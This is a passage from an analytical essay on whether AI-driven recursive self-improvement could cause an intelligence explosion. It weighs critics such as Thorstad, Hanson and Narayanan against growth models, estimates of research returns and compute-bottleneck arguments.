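Linear progress can also be fast. Suppose science advances by one step each time the world's research effort doubles. If effort doubles every twenty years, science advances in a straight line, one step every twenty years. If AI made effort double every year, the line would still be straight but twenty times as steep. Chollet's examples come from a time when new researchers took decades to raise and train, so we can't infer from them how steep the line would be with researchers that a company can copy. How long AI could keep effort doubling depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

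Yudkowsky agrees that bottlenecks matter. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to use ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. If so, bottlenecks would remove 95% of the potential speedup, but a year's progress would still take only about a week. A sceptic therefore has to estimate how much a bottleneck would slow progress, as well as show that it exists.

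### Thorstad's demand for evidence

In "Against the singularity hypothesis", published in *Philosophical Studies*, the Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim rests on undersupported assumptions about growth and that its proponents bear the burden of proof.

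The claim requires growth to continue for a long time. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, and a thousandfold increase takes about ten. Evidence that AI can help with the first doubling therefore supports only a small part of the hypothesis. Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow: ideas get harder to find, the slowest essential step holds back any process, and physics limits the hardware. He also points to chess, Go and weather forecasting, where exponential increases in computing power have produced only roughly linear gains in performance.

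His criticism is easiest to see in a formula from Bostrom's 2014 book:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, because the two increases cancel out.

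Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance could be low around the human level, partly because an AI that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb a whole library, though it can only do that once. Thorstad wants evidence that recalcitrance would stay low through repeated doublings, and he thinks neither Bostrom nor Chalmers provides it.

One published response, *rebooting the singularity*, defends the singularity hypothesis on philosophical and empirical grounds. It also describes a more modest hypothesis, a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. Three quick doublings followed by a slowdown might fit that description and would be enough to worry a government, but they would fall far short of what Thorstad attacks. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which hypothesis should be called the singularity.

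Some of Thorstad's reasons are weaker than others. Physical limits will matter eventually, but chips are still far from them, and owners can also build more chips. The evidence from chess depends on the scale used to measure skill. Under the standard rating formula, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a claim of "orders of magnitude more" intelligence is hard to support and about as hard to refute.

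His basic demand is fair, though, and the people who have tried hardest to meet it have made little progress. Davidson and colleagues think the software loop is about as likely as not to accelerate by itself. Those odds justify taking an explosion seriously, but not calling it the default outcome. Thorstad's argument also gives no strong reason to be confident that growth will fizzle out.

### Hanson's economy of small innovations

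Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, debated this with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008. MIRI later collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a scenario where one AI, perhaps in somebody's basement, improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world.

Hanson objected to the idea that a single system would run ahead of everyone else, but not to the idea of very fast growth. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of about 250 the first time and 60 the second. Another jump of that size would leave the economy doubling every three weeks to three months, and Hanson thought machine intelligence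 was a likely cause of such a jump.

He argued that large breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from a huge number of small improvements made by different people in different places. These improvements spread because companies sell them, rivals copy them, and employees take what they know to their next job. A project that does 1% of the world's AI research would have to become 99 times as productive just to match everyone else combined, and meanwhile the others would be learning from it. On this view, the leader would do better to trade with the rest of the world than to try to outrun it.

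Yudkowsky's main counterexample was our own species. Humans far surpassed chimpanzees without trading innovations with them, because the important changes were in the brain, where chimpanzees couldn't copy them. He expected AI designs to be similarly hard to share, since nobody can easily paste part of one mind into another. The comparison has a weakness because AI companies, unlike species, can copy each other's methods by reading published papers, hiring each other's staff and testing each other's products.

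The two also disagreed about what makes an AI capable. Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, the basic design of the mind, while Hanson emphasised content, the many particular things it knows. Hanson spoke well of Cyc, a long-running project in which people typed common-sense facts into a computer. That method worked far less well than training on raw text, but Hanson's emphasis on content has held up better than his support for Cyc. In Patel and Han's comparison, better data had saved about three times as much compute as better model designs.

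So far the race has looked more like Hanson's picture. In December 2026, either Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came from rival companies, had the better score on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. This might change if a laboratory kept its best models for its own research instead of selling them, because its rivals would have less to copy. Companies already guard some of what they learn. METR estimated that Anthropic had made two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year, mostly thanks to AI. But Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic blacked out the most useful evidence because it said this evidence might help competitors.

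### AI as a normal technology

The best-known recent case for gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They find speed limits at each of three stages: the invention of new methods, the development of products, and people's decisions to use those products. They reject a fast takeoff and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

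One argument for gradual progress is that slow adoption delays the development of AI as well as its benefits. Cotra summarizes the reasoning in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can fix the failures. They have to wait for that data, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while the system still has bugs.

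Adoption can be slow even when it costs almost nothing. Narayanan, quoted by O'Reilly, says OpenAI's chief executive admitted that before GPT-5 came out, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7% of paying ones used the company's reasoning models on a given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on what an AI system can do are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a drug designed by a very capable AI would still need a clinical trial.

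In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) says he thinks AI companies can achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory. But he argues that this doesn't imply humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy or superintelligence, and that none of these four implies any other. "AI that builds its own successor" could mean a model that tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". It could also mean replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas feed into AI. He expects the first kind to make models faster and cheaper, because a program can measure speed and cost. He doesn't expect it to produce creativity, because nobody knows how to test for that.

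Programming is Narayanan's main example of how a job survives the automation of its central task. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish their projects 1.5 times as fast. He also reports that, over about two years of new models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while measures of reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent fails unpredictably 30% of the time, somebody still has to check everything it does.

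In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI now leads. Narayanan responded that handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process, making faster progress and setting off an intelligence explosion are different things. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He also worries that researchers who all consult the same few models will come to have the same ideas, so the field as a whole will learn less even though each researcher produces more. His own group's tests found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgement in open-ended research, but he doesn't rely on this result because developers might soon fix these weaknesses.

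However, an AI laboratory can use a new model for its own research without waiting for customers, regulators or doctors to adopt it. For this reason, *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates model improvement from wider economic change, and predicts that models will get better even though many barriers to that change will be hard to remove. Progress inside the laboratory could be very fast even if adoption elsewhere takes decades.

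Narayanan would answer that progress inside the laboratory isn't superintelligence, since a superintelligence is supposed to cure cancer and that takes ten to fifteen years of trials. This is partly a dispute about what "intelligence" means. If it means skill, a machine could be far better than any person at designing treatments before any patient had taken one. If it means results in the world, Narayanan is right that a laboratory can't produce it alone.

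His claims about creativity have held up less well. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs followed within five months. They are significant exceptions, but they fit his distinction between tasks that a program can check and those it can't. AI research contains plenty of both. A program can measure whether a change lowers a model's loss, but choosing which line of research should get the next year's computing budget takes judgement.

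The normal-technology argument is also less reassuring about danger than about jobs. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new tools. They want governments to strengthen society's defences, and they oppose most restrictions on what companies may release.

Some of the limits on speed are choices rather than facts about the world. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are, "and should be", outside the system, and Narayanan calls the human bottleneck in research a good thing because it keeps people in control. A company racing its competitors might see it as a delay and try to remove it. Narayanan accepts that AI improving AI with no people involved could upset the balance, and suggests that governments regulate it directly. He quotes a statement from OpenAI agreeing that nobody should pursue fully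 autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

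## Does AI research get harder faster than AI gets better at it?

An AI that improves its own software becomes a better researcher, but it also uses up the easier improvements. Economists have compared these two effects in human research for decades. Their equation gives a fairly simple condition for an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips, but measuring whether AI meets that condition is much harder.

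### The condition for acceleration

Let A stand for software efficiency. If A doubles, developers can get the same performance from half as much compute. Let R stand for research input, such as the number of researchers at work. An equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 gives the speed at which A rises:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many people make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows its effect:

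growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

If β is zero, a fixed team raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, the percentage falls as A rises.

Suppose first that people do the research and that their number doubles at a steady pace. Efficiency then eventually grows at a steady rate too, with R^λ and A^β growing equally fast. Each time R doubles, A doubles λ/β times. This ratio is r, the returns to research. Cumulative research eventually doubles as often as R does, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.

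Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so R is proportional to A and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without more people or chips. If r is below 1, progress slows down, and if r is exactly 1, it stays exponential.

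Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ − β = 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and if λ − β = −0.2, it takes 1.15 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, these small differences compound as follows.

| Total gain in efficiency | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
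| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 million-fold (20 doublings) | 3.6 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Infinite | 3.9 years | never | never |

The accelerating case can't continue forever, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky's infinite run of chip doublings can't. Every useful program needs some computation, so efficiency on a given chip has a ceiling. As software approaches that ceiling, improvements become harder to find, so β rises and r falls below 1.

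Acceleration could also end long before that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" that end because AI can improve only some parts of the process. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it cuts that step's compute a thousandfold, the total falls by slightly less than half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at 50% of the speed the chip allows can at most double in speed.

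Assuming that R is proportional to A is also a simplification. Better software may make each copy more capable as well as reduce the compute it needs, which would make R grow faster than A. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow R's growth.

### Harder ideas in the wider economy

In the 2020 paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied how research productivity changes over time. Their best-known case is Moore's law. By their count, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

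This figure shows that ideas are getting harder to find, which means that β is above zero. People often cite it as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but self-improvement slows down only if β is larger than λ. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, so r for chips was roughly 5.

The American economy as a whole has a much lower r. Economists measure its technology by total factor productivity, the amount it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that this rose by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input rose by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27. The method used by Bloom and his co-authors gave about 0.32.

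Erdil and colleagues then tested these data and found only weak evidence that research raises productivity. They couldn't reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that extra researchers make no difference. Research and productivity rose together so smoothly that 67 years of data help tell λ and β apart only about as well as three independent years would. The measure of research is also debatable, because Bloom and his co-authors divided spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. These problems don't make it likely that research is useless, but a figure of 0.3 depends on assuming that the measure counts the right people.

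### Estimates for software

Software is closer to AI research, and Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of it. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its rating gains into efficiency gains, counting about 99 points as a doubling, and measured research input by the number of test runs per day on the project's main testing system. With 255 measurements of efficiency, they could estimate the exponents separately, and got λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is about 0.83. At those values, if Stockfish could do its own research, each doubling of its efficiency would take about 6% longer than the last.

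A simpler method gives the opposite result. It divides the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in its number of tests (23%), which gives an r of 2.4. This method works well when both have been growing steadily for a long time. But Stockfish would have kept improving for a while even if the number of tests had stayed flat, and the method counts that improvement as a result of the growth in testing.

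For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. They measured research input by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They started with a very wide range of possible values for r and used that single rate to narrow it.

| Field | Pace of efficiency gains | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
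| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems, 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The range for Stockfish is two standard errors either side of the estimate, and the others are 90% intervals. Only the solvers for logic problems have a range entirely above 1, but Erdil and colleagues roughly inferred their pace of progress from another paper's statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, assuming that hardware doubled every two years. The reinforcement-learning row measures how much practice a system needs, not how much compute it needs.

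Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the same reasoning to language models. They use two estimates. The compute needed to train a model of a given quality halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of five to fourteen months, though this leaves out improvements made after pretraining. The price of running a model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, though this includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling of efficiency roughly every six months, compare this with the growth in the number of researchers, and conclude that r is probably above 1.

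A doubling every six months is a fourfold gain each year, so their conclusion holds if research input grows less than fourfold a year. They also argue that efficiency understates progress, because the most valuable advances let models do things no earlier model could do with any amount of compute.

There are three reasons to be less confident. The shortcut of comparing two growth rates overestimated r for Stockfish by a factor of three. Counting researchers leaves out their computers, which have also multiplied. People mostly estimate r in fields where software improved a lot, but Eth and Davidson mention a broad survey of algorithms in which nearly half the families saw essentially no gain in efficiency on very large problems over several decades.

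### How fast and how far

The size of an explosion would depend on r, but also on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research and how much further software can improve.

Recent AI progress has come from software efficiency and training compute each growing roughly fourfold a year. Together they multiply effective compute by about 16 each year, which is four doublings. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to provide all four. Matching three years of recent progress would then require 12 doublings of software efficiency, and matching ten years would require 40. Eth and Davidson guess that automating the research could cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month, the times are as follows.

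| λ − β | Three years of progress | Ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.3 months | 7.7 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 40 months |
| −0.2 | 29 months | 143 years |

Nobody has measured λ and β for AI research accurately enough to say which row applies. Even in the bottom row, where self-improvement slows down from the start, software improves about 4,000-fold in under two and a half years.

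Forty doublings is a factor of about 10¹², which is the most that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill guessed software might improve. In the top row, an explosion would therefore reach that limit within eight months.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated this process many times in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges each time. They put the chance of at least three years' progress in under a year at about 60%, and of at least ten years' progress at about 20%.

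The ceiling is the most speculative input. The estimate draws on interviews about how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the brain, and on other people's reviews of the answers. The co-author responsible for that part later accepted, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, that the range should have been much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range would presumably also include lower ceilings, but those would affect the odds of an extreme outcome less.

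### Gains that come only with scale

All these estimates for language models assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the eight-month figure, estimates on this basis that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They took a small modern language model, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested accounted for a factor of only 7.9. Including rough figures from other papers for better data and other improvements raised this to about 76, which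 left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Scale seems to account for most of the gap. Before 2017, language models were commonly LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry a running memory. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced them. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended these curves to a large 2023 training run and estimated that the switch to transformers had cut the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352. The later switch to Chinchilla's balance between model size and data cut it by another factor of 3.7. Counted in doublings, the two switches make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that they could reconstruct.

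Most of this saving grew without any new inventions. Companies adopted transformers once, and the advantage over LSTMs widened as training runs got bigger. In one of the paper's examples, developers train the same transformer design with more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

This is a serious problem for estimates of r. Dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research gives researchers credit for gains that came partly from bigger computers. In a software explosion, the stock of chips is by definition fixed, so those gains would stop.

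The finding is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test changes in training data, which saved more compute than better model designs did in Patel and Han's comparison. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed for savings that grow with scale, and the effect looked negligible. But that result came from fitting curves to many published models that differed in many ways at once, so the controlled experiments are better evidence on this point.

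Scale dependence can also count in favour of an explosion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that it could make the gain in capability at a fixed compute budget much larger when that budget is large. A laboratory that stopped buying chips today would still have an enormous number of them. If its AI found a design as far ahead of the transformer as the transformer is of the LSTM, the laboratory might get a gain of several hundredfold almost at once. Such a design would be hard to recognise, because its advantage could look modest, or even negative, in a small test.

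Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the pessimistic extreme with a formula in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until someone adds chips. They also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to larger runs because they knew larger runs were coming. If researchers, human or artificial, expected to have the same chips for years, they would look for ways to use those chips better, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

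### A calibration from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also made the most recent estimate of r. They took pretraining efficiency and research input, counting both staff and chips, to be tripling each year. Equal growth rates give an r of 1, exactly the threshold.

They collected several other estimates of efficiency growth. With research input still at threefold growth, the same division gives very different answers depending on the estimate.

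| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

Research input is also uncertain. AI labs now spend far more compute on agents that write research code, so input has probably grown faster than threefold lately. That would lower r unless efficiency gains have sped up to match.

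The more original part of Cunningham and colleagues' calculation covers the present, when people still do much of the research and R isn't yet proportional to A. They ask how much research productivity rises as models improve on Epoch AI's capability index. Across models, each doubling of training compute comes with about 4.5 more points, and they assume the same gain for each doubling of efficiency. With r at 1, acceleration sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research productivity, which requires research productivity to rise roughly 15% per index point.

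Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so each doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by about half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. If so, better AI raises research productivity even less.

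This is decent evidence that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about what comes next. The 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that the loop will pass the threshold soon. Eth and Davidson's argument is also about a later stage, when AI does all the research. If research input then rises in proportion to efficiency, the outcome depends only on r, and the available estimates of r for language models fall on both sides of 1.

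In July 2026 METR tested more directly how quickly AI researchers run out of ideas, by giving AI agents the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% improvement in speed. The agents found their first improvements for less, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and a colleague, Manish Shetty, compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly clear the low branches and then get little from further search. If agents in the big laboratories work the same way, running more copies would add much less than the simple equation implies. But the agents' results come from a single run on a task that people had already worked on extensively, and a better model might find improvements that these agents missed.

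## Can more AI researchers make up for a fixed supply of chips?

The simple condition for a software explosion counts researchers as the only research input, but researchers also need compute to run experiments. If a million AI researchers had to share today's chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for results.

No theory reliably predicts whether a change to a model's design, data or training will improve it, so researchers usually train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. By the 6 × N × D formula, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about three and a half days. Training a model of Chinchilla's size takes 4,900 times as much compute, which would take a thousand H100s 17 days at the same speed.

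Most of the compute that laboratories use for research and development goes to tests like these. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of this compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. A laboratory that divides its compute this way and trains one flagship model can run nine experiments as large as the flagship run, or 9,000 experiments a thousandth of that size. If it had a million AI researchers, there would be one small experiment for every 111 of them.

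AI researchers run on the same chips that experiments need. If the cluster that could run 116,000 copies of a model did so, it would have no capacity left for experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may have been tiny to begin with, but the company evidently thought the extra labour was worth the chips.

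### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of each input. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a standard one to AI research:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labour, whether human or artificial. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ).

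If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1 (ρ is negative), the two inputs are complements. Extra labour then helps for a while, but a fixed supply of compute limits output, just as a bakery with one oven can bake only so much bread however many bakers it hires.

When ρ is negative, the formula limits how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If a is 0.5 and K and L both start at 1, Y also starts at 1. If K then stays fixed while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a^(1/ρ) × K. With ρ at −0.5, this is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so progress could never be more than four times as fast as at the start, however many researchers there were.

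| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

The ceiling also depends heavily on a. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, a equals compute's share of its research spending at the starting point. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two-thirds. With a = 2/3, the ceiling drops from 32 to 7.6 for ρ = −0.2, and from 4 to 2.25 for ρ = −0.5.

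Even at the ceiling, progress would slow over time, because ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one take 1.41 times as long, which is close to what Erdil and colleagues found for Stockfish, ten doublings would cancel a 32-fold speedup. If the first doubling would take six months at today's pace, and the laboratory has unlimited AI labour from the start, all ten would take 14 months with a ceiling of 32, about 9 years with a ceiling of 4 and 19 years with a ceiling of 2. A low ceiling therefore rules out anything like an explosion, while a ceiling of 32 still allows a thousandfold gain in little more than a year.

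*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the conditions under which progress could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, r must also be above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, ideas would have to become easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

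When the elasticity is exactly 1, more labour always helps, but only in proportion to labour's share of spending. If compute's share is two-thirds, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress tenfold, and the threshold for r rises from 1 to 3. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates then fall below the threshold. Their central estimates of r for three fields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. Dividing these by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, compared with the original threshold of 1.

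### What four laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from how laboratories responded to prices. The elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory increases its compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute. Over the past decade, compute became much cheaper relative to pay.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, with fewer than 30 observations in total. Pay figures come from company accounts where available and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and similar sources. Compute prices are based on chip rental rates.

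The baseline version treats compute as the input and gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. At that value, if researchers' pay rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, a laboratory would use about 380 times as much compute per researcher. On this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion.

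The alternative version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It replaces compute with the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

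The same spending data can support opposite answers, depending on whether the price of compute is measured per operation or per frontier experiment. Each operation became cheaper, but the biggest training runs grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment of that size rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, the laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If they did so because compute was getting cheaper, they were probably using it in place of researchers. But if the share grew while experiments were getting more expensive, the laboratories probably couldn't replace those experiments with more researchers.

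The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier experiments at one-third for every company in every year, and they warn that the frontier estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute on experiments implies that research compute was nine times training compute. Their results would be the same with any other constant ratio, but would change if the ratio had shifted over the years.

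The baseline estimate is not very stable either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, it fell to 0.89. That is slightly below 1, which counts against an explosion, though the margin of error includes 1. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Evidence from ordinary industries

Epoch AI used evidence from manufacturing to argue for a bottleneck before anyone had data from AI laboratories. One study of American factories estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. With a = 0.5, this implies a ceiling of about five times the current pace. Forethought reports that estimates of ρ in the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the current pace.

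Forethought gives several reasons not to apply these figures to AI research. One is that economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would raise that ratio by many orders of magnitude. In the formula, doubling labour raises output by 33% if ρ is −1 and by 41% if ρ is 0, and economists would struggle to distinguish the two values in factory data. But with a thousand times the labour, output would about double if ρ is −1 and rise about 32-fold if ρ is 0.

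A manufacturer that suddenly has many more workers may have no use for them next month, but over the years it can reorganise production around them, so long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero than short-run ones. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks, though they would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

The factory estimates also measure only the effect of having more workers, not more intelligent or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much AI progress would speed up if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was sixfold. If better researchers count as more labour in the formula, a sixfold gain exceeds the ceiling for ρ = −0.5. These guesses are weak evidence, but unlike the factory estimates, they are about AI research.

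### Getting more out of the same chips

A laboratory can get more out of a fixed number of chips by choosing better experiments. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine a company replacing each member of staff with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much labour, while its compute kept growing as usual.

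Most of the five thought that the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. But they saw a lot of waste that extra labour could remove. AI staff could watch every run, stop the hopeless ones early and catch subtle mistakes, such as designing an experiment around the wrong question and realising only after it has run. One researcher thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so a company that planned more carefully might run more of those. Another thought people were already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get.

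The five interviewees' estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 2 to 20 times. With a = 0.5, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labour corresponds to a ρ of about −1, and a 20-fold speedup to about −0.07. Five people recruited through the interviewers' contacts can't settle the value of ρ, but their estimates span nearly the whole range in dispute.

Some improvements hardly need experiments. The interviewees mentioned scaffolding, the programs and instructions around a model that help it carry out a task, and fine-tuning, which takes a small fraction of the compute of pretraining. AI workers could also write high-quality training data or make existing code run faster. Whitfill and Wu mention that Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. A laboratory needs only some of these methods to work, but it could exhaust the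 ones that need little compute and be left with those that need big experiments.

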